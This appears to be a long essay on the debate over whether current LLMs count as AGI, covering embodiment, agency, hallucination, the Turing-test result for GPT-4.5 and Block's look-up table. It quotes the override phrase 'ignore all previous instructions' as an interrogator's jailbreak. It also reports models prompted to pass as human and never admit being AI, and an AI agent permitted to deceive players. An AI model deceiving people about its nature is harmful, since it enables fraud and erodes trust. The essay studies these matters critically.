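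That overstates the journal's role. Martin Peterson, who was sympathetic to the conclusion, noted on Daily Nous that the article was a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper. *Nature* also published critical letters, including Vannacci's and a shorter version of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Their objections include that the article weakens the historical meaning of AGI.

By September, industry leaders were making the same claim. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither defined AGI or specified a test. Chen and colleagues had given a definition and listed their evidence, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree.

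### Embodiment

Much of the article consists of replies to objections. Some are about whether good performance can establish intelligence at all, such as the charge that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine their training data. Others are about something that humans have and LLMs seem to lack.

Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body, and that people demand one only when judging AI. They reason that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias".

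Daniel Story replied at Daily Nous that the article's own starting point is human-centred, since it defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks a human can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in that sense. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control isn't cognitive, or rely on breadth and depth instead, because none of the domains they list requires movement. But they would then have to explain why the abilities that count are the ones a person can show through a keyboard.

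In the same discussion, Will Conner rejected the charge of bias. Conner knew of no serious expert who requires a specifically human body, and many call some molluscs intelligent. The usual reason for requiring a body is that a generally intelligent system must get feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Hawking could do that, so Conner thought it wrong to group him with a brain in a vat.

Duraisamy, who broadly supports the article, describes systems that are a better answer to Conner than the example of Hawking. Current models can write code, run tests, query databases and revise their work based on the results. They respond to feedback, although most of it comes from other software rather than the physical world.

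### Agency

Chen and colleagues grant that today's LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted. Even AI agents that write software usually start only when a user gives them a task. But Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people confuse it with intelligence because humans have both.

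Conner was surprised by how little argument the commentary offered. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Someone who holds this view can agree that agency and intelligence are different and still think that general intelligence requires agency.

A contributor to Leiter Reports developed the objection further, arguing that in a truly unfamiliar situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always decides that, the general intelligence belongs to the user and the system is only a versatile tool. The contributor also considered the oracle a poor comparison, because people thought a divine purpose lay behind its answers and its passivity was a choice.

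Another contributor replied that the lack of independent goals is probably more a product choice than a technical limit. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to set subgoals and return to them when another approach fails. Companies have good reason not to let their products develop unpredictable goals, but researchers have experimented with agents that invent their own goals.

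These examples weaken the claim that LLMs could never have agency, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a subgoal still serves a task that someone else chose. But schools and employers routinely judge people's intelligence by how well they do tasks set by others. The oracle example can't settle whether general intelligence includes choosing one's own tasks, since anyone who thinks it does will deny that the oracle would be generally intelligent.

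### Hallucination

LLMs sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which AI researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common and that it doesn't rule out general intelligence, because humans have general intelligence despite their false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions.

Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that the word "hallucination" makes two different things sound alike. In Freschi's view, an LLM picks the wrong statistical correlate and can therefore make mistakes quite unlike a person's. A commenter called nikolasdi argued that a philosophy professor who answered a series of questions could say roughly where the answers might be weak, and would probably be right. The commenter thought an LLM's errors were unpredictable by comparison.

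Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this contrast. People and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement. The models tended to give confident classifications even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material they received.

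David Duffy defended the article by comparing LLMs' failings to neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, which do not show that a patient lacks general intelligence. His comparison and the article's reply both counter the idea that mistakes, even strange ones, disqualify a system. They are less effective against nikolasdi, who accepts that people make mistakes too but complains that an LLM gives little warning of its mistakes.

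### Learning efficiency

Children learn many concepts from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that how fast someone learns is different from how good they become. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in one.

Freschi thinks the analogy understates the gap, because the slower chess player takes only ten times as long, while an LLM needs billions of pieces of data to do what an infant does with very few. Freschi takes this to suggest that the infant recognizes a pattern, while the LLM depends on the quantity of data. Duffy accepts the difference in data but doubts that it makes the two kinds of learning incommensurable. Joshua Harris thinks it is strong evidence that they are. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser quotes, expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than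 a person and to learn better.

The chess example also depends on measuring intelligence by the level of skill a learner reaches. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns, so by his definition, if two players were equally good, the one who learned faster would be more intelligent.

Newer models also complicate this objection. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it must infer the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Bach's complaint still applies because the model had already trained on enormous amounts of data, but the model could evidently learn quickly in a new setting. The organization that runs the benchmark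 cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Supporters and critics

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote in a comment at Leiter Reports that the article's claim had been true for more than two years. The next commenter wrote "of course not". Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, then announced that he would publish only comments that gave arguments.

Peterson found the article "pretty good and convincing". Duraisamy had never seen a better presentation of the arguments, but preferred to speak of "jagged" AGI, which performs some cognitive tasks like an expert and fails at others, and "operational" AGI, which is judged by what it does. Duraisamy thought that AGI without the word "jagged" was close but had not yet arrived.

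Leiter's own objection was that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions. Judges sometimes leave political or economic reasons out of those opinions, and an LLM has no access to those reasons. Another contributor replied that this is ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Leiter answered that it still makes LLMs less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing.

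Another commenter at Leiter Reports complained that Chen and colleagues lower their standards when it suits them. They don't require LLMs to match the best specialists, because no human masters every field, but the commenter objected that no human has an LLM's memory, data or energy supply either. The commenter compared calling the result intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". The comparison is a fair warning against being too impressed. It is less clear that using more resources changes what the ability is, since a calculator still does arithmetic even if it uses more electricity than it needs.

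Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers design LLMs to produce language that seems thoughtful, so using that language as evidence of thought is circular. Salvaggio grants that the objection is weaker for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of a correct mathematical proof. In the Turing test, the model had instructions to seem human and the judges had to decide whether it was, so the circularity is a greater problem for the 73% result than for most of the evidence in the expert tier.

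One contributor to Leiter Reports took a middle position. The contributor argued that LLMs have already mastered some real aspects of human intelligence, including the ability to go beyond their training data, but have barely started on others, which might require a biological body or emotional experience. The contributor called them "uncanny partial agents", at least as powerful as humans in some ways and much weaker in others.

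## The view that the test measures humanlikeness

Chen and colleagues treat the 73% result as evidence of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen, who produced the result, maintain that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but they suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how closely a witness's behaviour matches what people expect of a human. Intelligence is one of the things people expect, but it is no longer what most often reveals that a witness is a machine. Jones and Bergen asserted the humanlikeness view outright in the preprint but offer it as "one interpretation" in the published paper.

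On this reading, Turing's choice of test made sense in 1950. No machine could then discuss a sonnet or solve a chess problem put to it in English, so an interrogator could expect to identify the machine by its lack of intelligence. Computers have since overtaken people at chess and arithmetic, so an interrogator now has to look for something else to identify the human.

### What the interrogators asked about

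Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the kinds of questions interrogators asked the witnesses. A game could fall into several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Approach | Examples | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | What have you been up to? What do you do for work? | 61% |
| Social and emotional | Opinions, feelings, jokes, insults | 50% |
| Direct | Are you a bot? | 19% |
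| Situational awareness | The weather, the time, the game's interface | 13% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Sums, logic, general knowledge, current events | 12% |

GPT-4o did the sorting, following a written scheme. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, earlier studies had found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The figures are probably roughly right, though not accurate to the percentage point.

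The 12% if anything overstates how many interrogators tested the witnesses' intellect in the way Turing imagined, because the category also covers asking who the president is or what colour an apple is, and switching to a foreign language. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer regard knowledge and logic as signs of a human being. The percentages are also consistent with a more mundane explanation, that the game looked like a messaging app and people behaved as they usually do in one.

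Even so, an interrogator had good reason to avoid such questions. A question helps only if humans and machines tend to answer it differently. Let *h* be the chance that a human answers correctly and *m* the chance that the machine does. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the witness is human by *h*/*m*. For a sum such as 4 × 28, both chances are close to 1, so a correct answer barely changes the odds. Machines are more likely than people to know the answer to an obscure question. If 5% of people and 90% of machines could answer it, the ratio is 1/18, and a correct answer is strong evidence that the witness is a machine.

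Interrogators were most accurate in the few games where they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Jones and Bergen caution that the tactics themselves may not have helped, since skilful interrogators may have been more likely to use them. Questions about the weather or about human experience were among the least useful. A model asked to describe being in love, for example, can draw on the enormous amount of writing about it in its training data.

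The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, while the Prolific workers were more likely to ask about emotions or try to get a witness to say something taboo. But the undergraduates were more accurate with every approach except one, so their choice of questions can't explain most of their advantage and is little evidence that the test measures intellect. It may have helped that they knew the same slang and lunch spots as the human witness.

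### What decided the verdicts

The reasons interrogators typed after each game are more direct evidence, because they concern the verdict itself. The largest group, 27%, cited linguistic style, such as a typo or informal wording. Another 23% cited how the conversation went, such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Few cited knowledge or reasoning, and many could name nothing in particular. One interrogator, who was 80% sure that GPT-4.5 without a persona was the human, wrote of "something about the way Witness B answered my questions".

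When interrogators did mention knowledge, they often took a lack of it as a sign that the witness was human. "They didn't know something that any AI should know," one wrote. Verdicts that cited ignorance were among the most accurate, along with those that cited how directly a witness handled questions. Turing had expected a machine to fake mistakes in arithmetic, but a modern language model has to hide most of what it knows to pass as human. The persona prompt told the model not to show expansive knowledge of the world.

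Benjamin Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing knowledge. Humanlike fallibility may well have helped GPT-4.5, but the accuracy figures complicate this explanation a little. If verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were usually right, the witness who seemed ignorant was usually the real person.

People's stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to their actual ones. Someone who has already settled on a witness may look back for a typo to justify the choice. But the win rates also support the humanlikeness reading. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA by any ordinary measure, yet without a persona it did no better. GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities with and without a persona, yet its win rate doubled with one. If the test mainly tracked intelligence, GPT-4o should have done better than ELIZA, and adding a character description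 should have changed GPT-4.5's win rate much less.

### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect, the tendency to read human qualities into a program, comes partly from the habit of judging thought by speech, which serves people well with each other. *AI and its consequences for the written word* cites the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line "what is dimly said is dimly thought" and points out that readers of chatbots invert it, taking what is clearly said to be clearly thought. That inference isn't logically valid, although its conclusion may happen to be true.

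Critics of the Turing test have long objected that people tend to see minds even in very simple programs. Turing held that if people can't tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. But if people see minds so readily, their failure to tell the difference may be due to their own poor judgment, and so be weak evidence that the machine is intelligent.

Some of the games that ELIZA won support this. One interrogator was 99% sure that ELIZA was the human because it had "a sense of reasoning", though ELIZA only matches patterns and fills in templates. Another was completely certain, and took ELIZA's inability to follow the conversation for the confusion of a "typical confused person" with nothing to talk about.

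Other interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. One, who was only slightly confident, preferred it because it was "not helping, which AI doesn't know how to do". They were reasoning from their knowledge of commercial assistants, whose makers train them to be polite and useful. The reasoning was sensible, but it failed because nobody had told them that one possible opponent was a program from the 1960s. Their mistakes are poor evidence of gullibility, but they do support Jones and Bergen's reading, since ELIZA gained votes by being unlike ChatGPT rather than by seeming clever.

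One published game shows that a machine can win without being convincing. A Prolific worker talked to a person, witness A, and to ELIZA, witness B, and picked ELIZA as the human with 87% confidence. The worker explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile," presumably referring to witness A. The worker seems to have expected people to be civil to strangers and ruled out witness A for being hostile. Because exactly one witness had to be human, that left ELIZA. In other games, interrogators had treated rudeness as a sign of humanity, so the same behaviour could win or lose a game depending on who was judging.

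The ELIZA effect can't easily explain GPT-4.5's score. In both populations, GPT-4.5 with the persona won far more often than ELIZA did. The format also limits the effect, because an interrogator who sees a mind behind any fluent text will see one behind both witnesses and still have to choose between them. But the effect may grow stronger as the text gets better, in which case ELIZA's 23% would understate the effect's influence on games with a modern model.

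### Judging against an idea of a human

Interrogators can compare a witness only with their own ideas of how people and AI behave. Jones and Bergen use this to explain how a machine could seem more human than real people. The machine can fit an interrogator's idea of a person better than a particular person does, or it can differ more from the interrogator's idea of an AI.

Suppose every witness had a fixed score for how human it seemed, and interrogators always picked the witness with the higher score. The machine's win rate would then be the share of human witnesses who scored below it. A rate of 50% would put it level with the median person, and GPT-4.5's 73% would put it ahead of roughly three people in four. Real interrogators disagree with one another, so the scores aren't really fixed, but this simplified model shows that a machine can win more than half the time without exceeding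 the human range. If two people competed as witnesses, one might also win most of the time because of a livelier manner.

GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people given the same instructions would have matched GPT-4.5. That experiment would be inexpensive, and it would separate the appeal of the character from the model's skill in playing it.

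A pass therefore also depends on when the test is run. Interrogators in 2025 took rudeness and lowercase typing as signs of a human partly because the assistants they knew were polite and punctuated properly. As people meet more machines that are rude and type in lowercase, those signs will become less useful, and the same model with the same prompt could do worse against better-informed judges.

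A defender of the test can object that this draws the line between humanlikeness and intelligence in the wrong place. Judging how much to say, when to joke and what a stranger is likely to know takes social intelligence. Jones and Bergen partly agree, describing the interrogators as focusing on the "social, emotional, and cultural aspects of intelligence". So the disagreement with Chen and colleagues is smaller than the contrast between "humanlikeness" and "intelligence" suggests. But much of the social judgement in these games came from the people who wrote the persona prompt. Bergen observed that the models could appear humanlike but seemed less able to work out what that would take. The short prompt instructed GPT-4.5 to convince someone it was human, and it still lost almost two thirds of its games.

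Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) write in *RogueAI* that few researchers treat passing the Turing test as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. They explain that the test relied on fluent, relevant text being a rare sign of thought, and such text is now everywhere.

### The objection that the model won by cheap tricks

If style decided so many verdicts, GPT-4.5 may have won by using lowercase letters and leaving out apostrophes. Jones and Bergen concede that the interrogators' reasons give this some support, but reply that in a three-party test the machine wins only when an interrogator picks it over a real person. Because the person is plausible too, the machine has to appear more human than half of the people it meets to pass. They conclude that a model might fail for superficial reasons but can't pass through tricks alone.

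The first part of the reply is right and corrects a common misunderstanding. If a trick had only made GPT-4.5 believable, interrogators would have faced two believable witnesses and picked GPT-4.5 as the human about 50% of the time.

The conclusion is too strong, though. A real person has a whole life to draw on, but this raises the standard for a machine only to the extent that interrogators ask questions that bring it out. Each side sent about four messages, and much of the conversation was small talk, so a witness had few chances to show anything deeper than style. An interrogator who decides on style alone can choose the machine, however rich the person's inner life may be. ELIZA, for example, beat a hostile human without any trick.

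The comparison between the two models is a better defence. LLaMa-3.1-405B had the same persona prompt, with the same slang and missing punctuation, but won 56% of its games, while GPT-4.5 won 73%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so something besides the list of tricks mattered, perhaps how well each model judged when to use them or stayed in character. But the experiment can't show whether that was intelligence, a better grasp of casual English, or a manner that people liked.

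The tricks were still necessary in this experiment, since neither model passed in both populations with the short prompt.

### Standing in for a stranger

Jones and Bergen think the test measures something of practical importance, whether or not it measures intelligence. They call this substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. Judging this requires no theory of what mind or intelligence is. For example, a shop can check whether its customers notice that a machine has replaced the person who answered their messages, and the result matters to the staff whether or not the machine understands anything.

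The experiment supports a fairly narrow version of the claim, that GPT-4.5, with a suitable prompt, could take the place of a stranger in a short typed chat. Jones and Bergen infer that such systems could replace parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations. Even that work involves more than sounding like a person, because a customer who wants a refund also needs somebody to arrange it. Their suggestion that machines could also become substitutes for friends, colleagues and romantic partners is a much larger inference. A friend shares years of history and can telephone or visit, and the interrogators could not test for any of that.

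The experiment probably understates the risk in one respect. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it, while someone answering a message at home may never consider that the sender could be a machine. People who only read a conversation, as most people on a public forum do, may be even more vulnerable. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of earlier Turing tests and judge whether the witness was a human or an AI. These readers were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions, and did worse than chance overall.

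Some researchers would prefer AI developers to stop treating the replacement of people as the goal. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarizes an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They argue that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI. In their view, evaluators should stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person, and instead ask whether its abilities suit a particular role, whether working with it strengthens people's own skills, and whether its use benefits society. A model that is judged human 73 percent of the time when given a persona could still do badly on all three.

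### Counterfeit people and the duty to disclose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for humans "counterfeit people" in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. Jones and Bergen also use the comparison with counterfeit money. Forged banknotes cheat the people who accept them and make everyone warier of real notes. Similarly, if any friendly stranger online might be a machine, people have reason to trust real strangers less. Jones and Bergen also worry that people will spend more of their time with simulated company, giving whoever controls it influence over their opinions and behaviour.

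Fraud is the more immediate concern. Jones described the Turing test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models". This is fair because the machine has to deceive to win, while the human witness can tell the truth. Bergen mentioned people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. Such schemes often depend on people believing that a bot is human, and the experiment shows that a model can make them believe it. It doesn't show how often people would then hand over a number or change their vote, since the interrogators had nothing to lose and nobody asked them for anything.

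Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how accurate an interrogator was. Each person played at most four games, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage, but its results give regular chatbot users no reason to think they are better at telling a model from a person.

Lawmakers have tried to prevent people from mistaking an AI for a human. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or to systems authorized by law for detecting and prosecuting crime. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the duty takes effect.

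The San Diego results suggest that the exception for obvious cases should be narrow for text chat, since observant people who were looking for the machine usually picked the wrong witness. The results also show why the duty will be hard to enforce against people who mean harm. GPT-4.5 was instructed never to say anything suggesting it was an AI, and a fraudster can give a model the same instruction. LLaMa-3.1-405B is openly available, so someone can run a copy without a company there to add a notice.

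Disclosing that a speaker is a machine also doesn't show whether it is telling the truth. Candussio and colleagues built a game in which players questioned two AI agents about a fictional incident, knowing that both were machines and that one had permission to deceive them. In 415 completed games, played in Italian, people identified the deceiver 56.6% of the time, slightly better than chance. A simple rule based on which agent was less helpful, briefer and more hesitant got 75.6% right, so the text contained cues that most players did not use.

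## The view that performance cannot establish intelligence

Jones and Bergen question what passing one particular test means. Other critics hold that performance on any test is insufficient to establish intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers. Patrick Lin wrote at Daily Nous that the *Nature* commentary seemed to depend on behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind is nothing more than behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Lin thought this would be "a huge liability".

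Chen and colleagues can answer that they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Good performance can be good evidence of intelligence even if it doesn't guarantee it, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without guaranteeing one.

### Turing's reply about other minds

Turing answered an objection of this kind in his 1950 paper. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same is true of other people. Instead of arguing about this forever, he wrote, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test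 rather than doubt the existence of every mind but his own.

He also pointed out that examiners already use something like the game. In an oral examination, they try to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", a phrase that Rapaport quotes. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan.

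The computer scientist Lance Fortnow published a modern example, in which ChatGPT said it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós because Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real reason and not just more plausible text, and Fortnow admitted that relying on ChatGPT's explanation was somewhat circular. But Rapaport adds that people also make up reasons for their actions. Some patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres, for example, give confident but false explanations of their own behaviour.

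Chen and colleagues rely on the same comparison with other people. Anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind in a person therefore needs to give a reason to reject it in a machine.

### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that he argued would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in the machine.

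The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until time runs out. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. She serves the same purpose as the 19-year-old in GPT-4.5's persona prompt.

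The machine would give a sensible answer to anything anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence that the person can play chess.

Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is. He also doesn't require it to work as people do. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently. The machine he imagines isn't intelligent because it only searches a list. Block admits he can't say exactly how much richer the processing would have to be.

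Tim Maudlin used a look-up table of this kind to argue against the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from. He replied that a large enough table could do any cognitive task that people can set and answer through a keyboard.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block considers this himself, using an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

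(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The San Diego games were much shorter, with about four messages from each side. A smaller version of the machine would store only one reply to each message the interrogator might send at each point in the conversation. On Block's estimate, it would still need about (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ replies, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Most real messages were shorter than 20 words, which would reduce the total, but it would still be too large for a computer to store.

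Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a definition. If intelligence were simply the capacity to give sensible replies, anything with that capacity would have to be intelligent, however far-fetched. Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to exclude machines that rely on an impossibly large search. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

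He is right about the definition, so passing a Turing test does not entail intelligence. But Chen and colleagues also argue by inference to the best explanation, and an impossible machine is a poor explanation of a passing performance. A student could in principle pass an oral examination by memorizing an answer to every possible question, but examiners can safely ignore that possibility.

Maudlin replies that the size of the table never mattered. Once it is clear that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, he says, how large such a system has to be is an open question. He thinks LLMs have answered it by showing that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe.

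This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. LLMs are also much smaller than Block's lookup table. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A model of that size can't store a reply to everything an interrogator might type, so it has to work out most of its replies. Block's machine doesn't work out any of its replies, so his example can't show whether doing so the way an LLM does takes intelligence.

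Maudlin could still draw some support from Block's further suggestion that a fairly small set of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might be enough for a machine to do as well as people do. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so the machine's replies don't need to be perfect. The suggestion is most plausible for a short game made up largely of small talk.

### Maudlin on background knowledge

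Maudlin also argues, without relying on imaginary machines, that we understand intelligence from our own case and credit others with it when we have reason to think they are doing something similar, not just producing the same words. Part of that reason is knowing that a speaker has a human brain and isn't secretly reading answers off a phone.

He compares this to buying fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had been making convincing imitations and that some might be in the store, a quick look would no longer be enough. The apple would look the same, but its appearance would be weaker evidence that it grew on a tree.

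Probability theory gives the same result. Evidence changes the odds that a system is intelligent according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if intelligent) / P(behaviour if not intelligent)

Suppose an intelligent system would succeed at some task 90% of the time, and an unintelligent one only 1% of the time. Success then multiplies the odds that a system is intelligent by 90. If engineers train systems on human writing until even unintelligent ones succeed 60% of the time, success multiplies the odds by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in another. The look-up table does little to weaken the evidence, because it proves only that an unintelligent system's chance of success isn't exactly zero.

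Chen and colleagues can hardly object to the method, since an inference to the best explanation should consider everything known. It is reasonable to discount GPT-4.5's 73% heavily, because the model had learned from an enormous amount of human conversation, was instructed to seem human and used a prompt its operators had selected for this game. Like Salvaggio's charge of circularity, this discount should count for much less against a correct proof of an unsolved problem, because there was no human solution to imitate.

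Some of Maudlin's background facts are less clearly relevant. He mentions that AI systems aren't organic, didn't grow up and never went to school. These facts make an LLM unlike a person, but they don't obviously make it easier for an unintelligent system to do well. Maudlin would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

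Another commenter asked whether an LLM could ever perform so well that Maudlin would call it intelligent on that basis alone. "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not," he replied, citing the look-up table. The table shows that output can never guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that output could never be convincing evidence. Ten independent successes that each multiplied the odds that a system is intelligent by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 58. Maudlin's best response would be that the successes aren't independent, because a single talent for imitating human text could explain them all.

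### Whether token prediction explains everything

In the letter to *Nature*, Vannacci objects to treating people and LLMs as black boxes and comparing their outputs. Intelligence is the only available explanation for human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers know that LLMs work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", where a token is a word or part of a word. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so there is no need to appeal to intelligence. Establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

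No computer could meet that standard, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but the proposed test would rule out every machine that people understood well enough to build. It would also rule out humans if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, because intelligence would no longer be needed to explain human behaviour.

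Rapaport illustrates the underlying mistake with an example. If someone asked what he was doing, "firing neurons" would be a true answer, but he would also be writing an essay by firing them. In the same way, a model could solve a problem by predicting tokens. Turing had noticed in 1948 that when we can explain and predict what something does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". He concluded that the verdict depends partly on the observer, since one person might consider an object intelligent while another, who had discovered its rules, did not.

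Vannacci's explanation is also incomplete. Training rewards a model for predicting text but doesn't specify how the model should do it. To continue "4 × 28 =" correctly, a model might have memorized the answer or learned a method of multiplication. Either would improve its predictions, so the training goal alone doesn't show which happened. Leon Bergen likewise told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without knowing why they succeeded, and still lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged. Vannacci grants that the steps behind a particular output are hard to retrace, but those steps would show whether the model had reasoned or repeated something it had memorized.

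Training no longer consists only of token prediction. A contributor to Leiter Reports pointed out that developers also train models on human ratings of their answers and on large numbers of problems whose solutions a computer can check. The second method rewards the model for reaching a correct answer, whether or not its wording resembles anything in the original data.

### Parrots and what researchers find inside models

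In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for Vannacci's kind of suspicion. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they wrote that a language model's text has no basis in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that people dismissed early LLMs as parrots and as "autocomplete on steroids". An opinion piece at Big Think argues that the parrot story is outdated because evidence is increasing that the leading systems build structured internal representations of what they read about. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued more cautiously that being a token predictor doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent.

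Some contributors to Leiter Reports put the parrot objection in statistical terms. They argued that LLMs can interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. Estimating the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one is interpolation, while estimating next week's temperature from the same readings is extrapolation. As an example, one contributor said that LLMs showed no sign of producing original proofs. LLMs have since produced correct proofs for problems that mathematicians had left open, which is hard to reconcile with their argument.

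Another contributor doubted that the distinction applies to LLMs. Temperature varies along one dimension, so it is clear what lies between two readings. Text varies along so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the region the training examples enclose. By that measure, LLMs extrapolate nearly all the time. It is also hard to say where the region ends when the training data include much of the internet.

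The same contributor thought it more useful to ask what models do internally. Interpretability researchers try to answer this by identifying the parts of a model that perform particular functions. An early example was the discovery of "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and continue the new occurrence in the same way. They allow a model to pick up a pattern that it first meets in the prompt. Anthropic's 2025 research suggested that models can represent goals and plan before they write. A model composing a rhyme, for example, might choose the last word of a line before it writes the rest.

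These findings weaken the claim that "token prediction" explains everything, because a model that plans and a model that recites can both produce one token at a time. They don't establish general intelligence, since chess programs also plan. The contributor also warned that the reasoning a model writes out may not match the computation that produces its answer. Checking whether they match requires examining the model's internals, which judges in a Turing test can't do.

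### The same answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They also argue that, as psychologists learned long ago, very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new photographs, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly or apply the skill to other things.

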